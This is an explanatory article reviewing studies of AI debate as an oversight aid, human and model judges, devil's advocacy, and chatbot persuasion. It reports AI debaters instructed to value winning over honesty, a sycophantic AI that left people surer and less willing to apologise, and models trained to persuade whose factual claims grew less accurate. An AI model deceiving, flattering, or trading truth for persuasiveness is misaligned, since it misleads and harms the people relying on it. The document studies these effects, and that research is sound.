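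The two conditions differed in other ways too. People could question the adviser but could only read the debates, and the two debaters together could write twice as much as the adviser. The experiment also had no group that read two separate cases without replies, so it can't show whether the debaters' responses to each other mattered.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read about the 1970s ban and then judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, and 58.4% wasn't significantly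 better than guessing.

### Using people's confidence

A supervisor who collects verdicts from many people could keep only the confident ones. In the groups that Carro and colleagues used for this analysis, 61.3% of the answers given after a debate were right. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the answers, from about 60 people.

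This could be useful for training a model on human verdicts, because a developer can discard uncertain ones and pay more people to provide replacements. But a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong. The figures also don't show that reading a debate made people better at knowing when they were right, since people who know more about a subject may be more confident and more accurate even without reading a debate.

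Higher confidence does not reliably indicate higher accuracy. Average confidence increased from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Hearing the other side seems to have limited the increase, which was appropriate given how often people were wrong.

### Votes and discussions

The researchers tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their answers. The members never met. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

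The gain of nearly 20 points is about what one would expect from voting. Voting lowered accuracy before the debate, when people were wrong slightly more often than right, and raised it afterwards, when most were right. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. These votes reuse the answers in the table above, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works. After the debate, the advantage of weighting votes by confidence was only two groups out of 72.

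In groups where the majority had started with the wrong general belief, the accuracy of the weighted vote rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing.

Discussing the debate in a group did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The group members had all read the same debate, so they may have had little new to tell one another. In another version, one person talked with two models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

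### Models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

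Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed the usual threshold. The model did no better with a single adviser, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The small models' accuracy depended heavily on which argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These judges largely chose whichever argument they read first, so their scores are weak evidence of the quality of the arguments.

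The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This is easy to misread, because the five larger models had much less to correct. They were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate.

The researchers therefore tried to make the models start out wrong by telling them that they held a false general belief. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. But unlike people who are mistaken, the models were playing a part. They were told to answer from the assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge, while also being allowed to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. As the researchers acknowledge, the results may partly reflect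 how each model dealt with these conflicting instructions.

Models also discussed the debates in panels, again with assigned beliefs. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. An outvoted copy changed its answer somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong, though this difference could be due to chance.

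Panels of seven copies of the same judge did no better than panels of three. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different made-up backgrounds, such as religion and political affiliation, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

### Why people gained more

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The models used as judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, while most human participants hadn't come across them. The researchers also suggest, tentatively, that debate works best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not too much more. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability, and the small models too far behind. This explanation fits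 the human judges less well, because they improved even though the researchers presume they were the furthest behind the debaters.

If missing information is what matters, people might have gained as much from reading the facts in a short encyclopedia entry, without any argument, but no group in the experiment did this. In one debate, the side defending the true statement mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A reader who remembers Concorde can settle this without weighing the two cases. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Li Shi and colleagues in which people who read a debate between several AI personas changed their beliefs no more than people who saw conventional search results, but the debate offered some protection to people with a strong tendency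 towards bias.

The rules also made the false side easier to spot. The researchers required each debater to argue consistently with a general belief, so that the two wouldn't drift towards the same position. The debater with the false statement about the 1970s therefore had to argue as if working supersonic aircraft didn't exist. If it had been free to choose its own lie, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy, which a layperson would find much harder to detect.

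The answer key, however, may have made the measured benefit of debate smaller than the true one. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. One of the general beliefs they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. If the key is wrong or debatable in places, the study will have counted some people who judged the debate sensibly as mistaken.

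For questions like these, asking a good model directly is more accurate than reading a debate. The larger models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly without a debate, while people who read one were right less than 60% of the time. Debate becomes useful when there is a reason not to trust the model's direct answer, and the experiment used easy facts to imitate that situation.

### Claims people already disagree about

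In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, which they identified with questions such as whether masks protect against COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, using sources the researchers supplied, and the human judge could question both. In a second setup, called consultancy, the judge heard only one copy. The researchers told the debaters that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

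The first version of the study covered only COVID-19, with 68 judges, 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Across both topics, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points. This is stronger evidence for debate over a single adviser than the experiment on little-known facts, because it compares the two directly and has many more verdicts. However, each judge gave an average of about 13 verdicts, so the sample is less varied than it would be with a different judge for each session, and what judges learned in one session could have affected their answers in the next.

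Part of the advantage may again have come from the evidence debaters brought up. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the methods of persuasion and found that debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, while single advisers did so on 43% to 56%. Both rarely appealed to emotion.

On COVID-19 claims, debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs. It was only 4.7 points for sceptics, which could be chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups could also be chance (p = 0.13). Part of it arose because people with mainstream beliefs did somewhat worse than sceptics in consultancy, while the two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. Someone with generally sceptical beliefs can also judge a particular claim correctly, so these results don't establish that debate works for people who are already right and fails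 for those who most need it.

In the main debate group studied by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected about the same share of wrong answers whether people's general belief was right or wrong. It corrected 13 of 36 wrong answers (36%) among people with the wrong belief and 6 of 18 (33%) among people with the right one. Accuracy rose more among people with the wrong belief, from 20.0% to 44.4% compared with 61.7% to 70.2%, because they had more wrong answers to correct.

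The studies also measure improvement differently. Rahman and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues mainly compare answers before and after. By Rahman and colleagues' measure, debate leads consultancy in Carro and colleagues' results by 10.1 points for people with the wrong general belief and 11.9 points for people with the right one. So neither study gives much reason to think that a person's starting belief determines whether debate helps.

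Two studies found opposite effects from giving beliefs to model judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, its accuracy after a debate was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without that information. In the later study, models with assigned beliefs were far less accurate than the same models without them. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly the assigned beliefs override what a model already knows.

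Even when debate helps, many people don't correct their mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' three debate groups, 167 people began with the wrong answer, and 109 of them still gave it after reading the case against it.

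## Do people decide better when the AI argues against them?

Someone reading a debate between two models can weigh the arguments as an outsider, but a household that asks a chatbot to talk it out of signing for the variable loan has its own plan to defend. The reply can change how sure the household is, which loan it prefers, and how good its decision is, and any of these can change without the others. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people that distinguished switching sides after an AI response from becoming more or less convinced. Decision quality is harder to measure, and many studies leave it out.

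### Considering the opposite

Psychologists tested whether considering the opposite view reduces bias long before language models could argue with people. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran one experiment on how people take in new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility harder to overlook. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The sample was only 150 people, but the result is intuitive, since people who are only told to be fair aren't given anything specific to think about.

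Reading a chatbot's objection is closest to the version with the materials, because the reader doesn't have to come up with the opposing case. People can also think of opposing arguments themselves. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a figure that someone sees first, such as an asking price, pulls their estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the figure were less affected by it.

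Less bias doesn't guarantee a better answer, because people can overcorrect. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) measured accuracy directly. They proposed that a person can make one estimate, make a second based on deliberately different assumptions, and average the two.

Suppose a household expects the variable rate to average 5% over five years. It then asks itself why 5% might be wrong, decides that it has been too optimistic, and makes a second estimate of 8%. If the rate turns out to average 6%, the second estimate is worse than the first, missing by two points instead of one. But the average of the two estimates is 6.5%, which misses by only half a point, because the errors lie on opposite sides of the true figure and partly cancel.

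The second estimate can be quite bad and still help. If the first estimate misses by *e* and the second by *d*, with *d* negative when the two lie on opposite sides of the truth, the average beats the first estimate whenever

−3*e* < *d* < *e*.

In the example, any second estimate between 5% and 9% would have improved on the first. A second estimate of 4% would have made things worse by moving further in the wrong direction.

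Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The others simply made a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for the first group and 0.3% for the second. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students in the first group, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

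The advantage over guessing again is disputed. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and pointed out that about 20% of the second guesses in the comparison group were identical to the first, compared with 1% in the group that considered the opposite. When they used a measure of accuracy that didn't depend on this, the difference between the groups disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig concede in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), that the advantage depends on the measure. They add that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real obstacle that the method is meant to overcome. Both sides agree that averaging two estimates from the same person improves accuracy.

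The 7.1% may be the most useful figure for someone with a chatbot. It is a reason to consider asking the model for its own estimate before revealing one's own, and then averaging the two, instead of asking it to argue against an estimate it has already seen. This should work if the model's estimate is reasonably good and its errors differ from the user's. However, people with two estimates don't necessarily average them. *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) studied when people combine their estimates and when they try to pick the better one. Averaging also only works for quantities, such as interest rate forecasts, and not for choices such as whether to sign a contract.

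### Real and assigned disagreement

For choices like that, organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where a lawyer argued against making a candidate a saint.

There is fairly good evidence that people decide better when someone argues against them. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry more helpful than expert advice without conflict. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent builds a rival plan instead of only criticising the first one. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues compared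 groups using either technique with groups that tried to reach consensus. The groups using the techniques made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that assigned disagreement is a poor substitute for sincere disagreement. She describes one of her tests in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others also preferred a low sum. In some groups, a third person argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Participants then listed their thoughts about the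 case, and those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly thought of further support for their original view.

That experiment measured what people thought about, not how well they decided, so in 2001 Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated the solutions people came up with. A sincere dissenter led to better results than any of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The last advocate believed the argument, so being told to make it seems to have been enough to weaken its effect.

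In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

Experiments on groups at work have found similar results. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement between members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups to choose the best of four job candidates, with the relevant facts spread among the members. Groups whose members all began by favouring the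 same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided did better, even when nobody initially favoured the best candidate.

Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that groups with both had a weaker tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action.

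A chatbot that argues against a plan on request resembles the assigned advocate, because the user knows the objections were requested. If Nemeth's result carries over, the household may discount a good objection because it asked for one, even if the model would have raised it anyway. A model's recommendation of the fixed loan is closer to sincere dissent if it comes before the household has revealed its own preference, which is another reason to ask for the model's view first.

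People may not treat a model like a human dissenter. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* describes four studies, with 2,061 participants in total, in which people saw opposing messages as less biased and less intent on persuading them when the messages came from AI. This made people more receptive, but being more receptive doesn't necessarily mean deciding better. But IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* reports three experiments in which people tended to dismiss contradictory AI suggestions when events had matched their expectations, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. A household whose variable rate has caused no problems so far might dismiss an AI's warning in the same way.

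### Models that oppose a group

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a model as devil's advocate and measured whether the decisions were right. They put 350 people into 120 groups, mostly of three. Each group read the records of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. A separate AI program also gave a prediction, which was often wrong because the researchers had deliberately trained it on a biased sample.

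In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 also took part. It argued against either the group's majority view or the AI program's prediction, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or responded to people throughout the discussion. Groups were significantly more accurate than those without GPT-3.5 only when it argued against the program's prediction throughout the discussion.

The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). With four versions tested, the probability that at least one would reach significance by chance is up to one in five, so this is weak evidence.

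The program was right in only 37.5% of cases involving Black defendants with few previous offences, a group missing from its training data, so an advocate that opposed it argued for the right answer in the other 62.5%. Unexpectedly, the gain came mainly on the other defendants, where the program was right 62.5% of the time and the advocate was usually defending the wrong answer. If the effect is real, it probably came more from people examining the cases closely than from their accepting the advocate's conclusions.

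People in the most accurate groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. Schweiger's groups showed a similar pattern nearly 40 years earlier. A company would have rejected the only tool that seemed to work if it had chosen between them by surveying users.

A recent experiment with GPT-5 found a larger effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four shared with the whole group and two that only they had, so the group held ten ratings per candidate. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's own ratings pointed to the wrong candidate, so the group could only find the right one by sharing what its members knew.

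In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could step in. After each new message, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate, and it acted if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It gave playing devil's advocate a high score when people agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. The model never saw the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't steer the group towards the answer.

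Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. This is some of the better evidence for AI intervention, because the decision had a right answer and the groups were randomly assigned.

The experiment doesn't show that the disagreement caused the improvement. Most participants saw a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, and no groups received only one kind of help. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model had between four and five times the odds of voting unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer.

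Sharing more information explains at most part of the improvement. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model. When it wrote to each member privately, they revealed 1.9, not significantly more than in groups without it, yet these groups did just as well. Córdova and colleagues note that in earlier work, similar facilitation led people to share more without reliably improving their decisions.

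This kind of help suits the task unusually well because someone in the group always has the missing fact. Two partners choosing a mortgage may be in the same position if one knows their own overtime is about to end but hasn't thought to mention it. A person deciding alone has no partner who might know the missing fact, so any new fact has to come from the model.

Other group studies did not measure the quality of the decision. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, placed 96 people in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who held the minority view. When a model posted counterarguments of its own, people were more satisfied and found the atmosphere more flexible. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted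 them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe. The researchers asked about safety, engagement, satisfaction and workload, so a group could have scored well on all four and still picked the wrong option. One junior quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) thought that if the outcome would be the same either way, it was better to save energy and decide without AI.

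### Confidence without accuracy

Most people who ask a chatbot about a decision do so alone, often about a question with no known correct answer. Even a reply that simply agrees can affect them. TechCentral.ie describes a study in *Science* by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, in which a single exchange with an approving AI left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility, apologise or resolve a conflict.

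Asking for objections afterwards may not undo the effect of hearing agreement first. If people give agreement more weight than criticism, someone who hears both could end up more confident than they were at the start. That confidence may help a person who has been putting off a sensible change of job, but it isn't evidence that a choice is good.

When questions have right answers, access to an AI model can make people more confident but less accurate. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports a 2026 paper co-authored by the psychologist Valerio Capraro. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to the model. Capraro says confidence rose by a factor of 2.5. With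 access to the model, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in a repeat.

Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures don't measure how often AI advice is wrong in ordinary use. The experiments also tested advice rather than argument. They do show that a model can strongly influence people and make them feel better about their answers while leaving them worse off. Small financial rewards and penalties for the answers made people more cautious but didn't eliminate the effect.

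### Persuasion and truth

Chatbots can change firmly held opinions, sometimes clearly for the better. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed became about 20% less confident in it on average, and the effect remained two months later. Later work suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to make them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a reduction whether or not people recognised the AI as AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a similar result for false or unsupported beliefs among Democrats and Republicans.

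This is the best evidence that an opposing model can leave people better informed. But the researchers had the model argue only against false or poorly supported beliefs, so almost any loss of confidence counted as an improvement. A household that asks a model to argue against its plan doesn't know beforehand whether the plan is a mistake.

In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people were assigned sides on a social or political issue without a clear right answer and debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The experiment couldn't show whether people's new opinions were better than their old ones.

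Counting how many people change their minds doesn't measure whether they decide better. Suppose 100 households each have a mortgage plan, 70 of the plans are sound, and anyone who gives up a sound plan switches to a bad one, or the reverse. A chatbot that talks 40% of households out of their plans, regardless of quality, moves 28 to a bad plan and 12 to a sound one, leaving 54 with a sound plan. A second chatbot persuades 60% of the households with bad plans but only 10% of those with sound ones. It changes 25 minds instead of 40, but 81 households end up with a sound plan.

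So the less persuasive chatbot is the better adviser. To identify it, a trial has to include people who start with the right answer and count how many switch to a wrong one after using the model. A single household can't run that test on its own decision, and later interest rates won't show whether it decided well, because a sensible choice can turn out badly. Karpathy likewise can't tell from his change of mind about his blog post whether the model improved his judgment or only persuaded him.

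Developers who try to make a model more persuasive may make it less accurate. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Special training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and changes to the prompt by as much as 27%, mostly by getting the models to supply more information. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate. A user who asks a model for the most convincing case possible, with plenty of facts, is giving it much the same instruction as the prompts in these experiments.

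People also respond to things that have no bearing on the truth. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports that patients found a doctor more or less credible depending on whether an AI assistant agreed with the diagnosis. Patients would be right to trust the doctor less when the assistant disagreed if it was usually correct, but the study measured their impressions, not whether they got better care. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it gave them false information. Giving them a way to verify its claims made them more sceptical.
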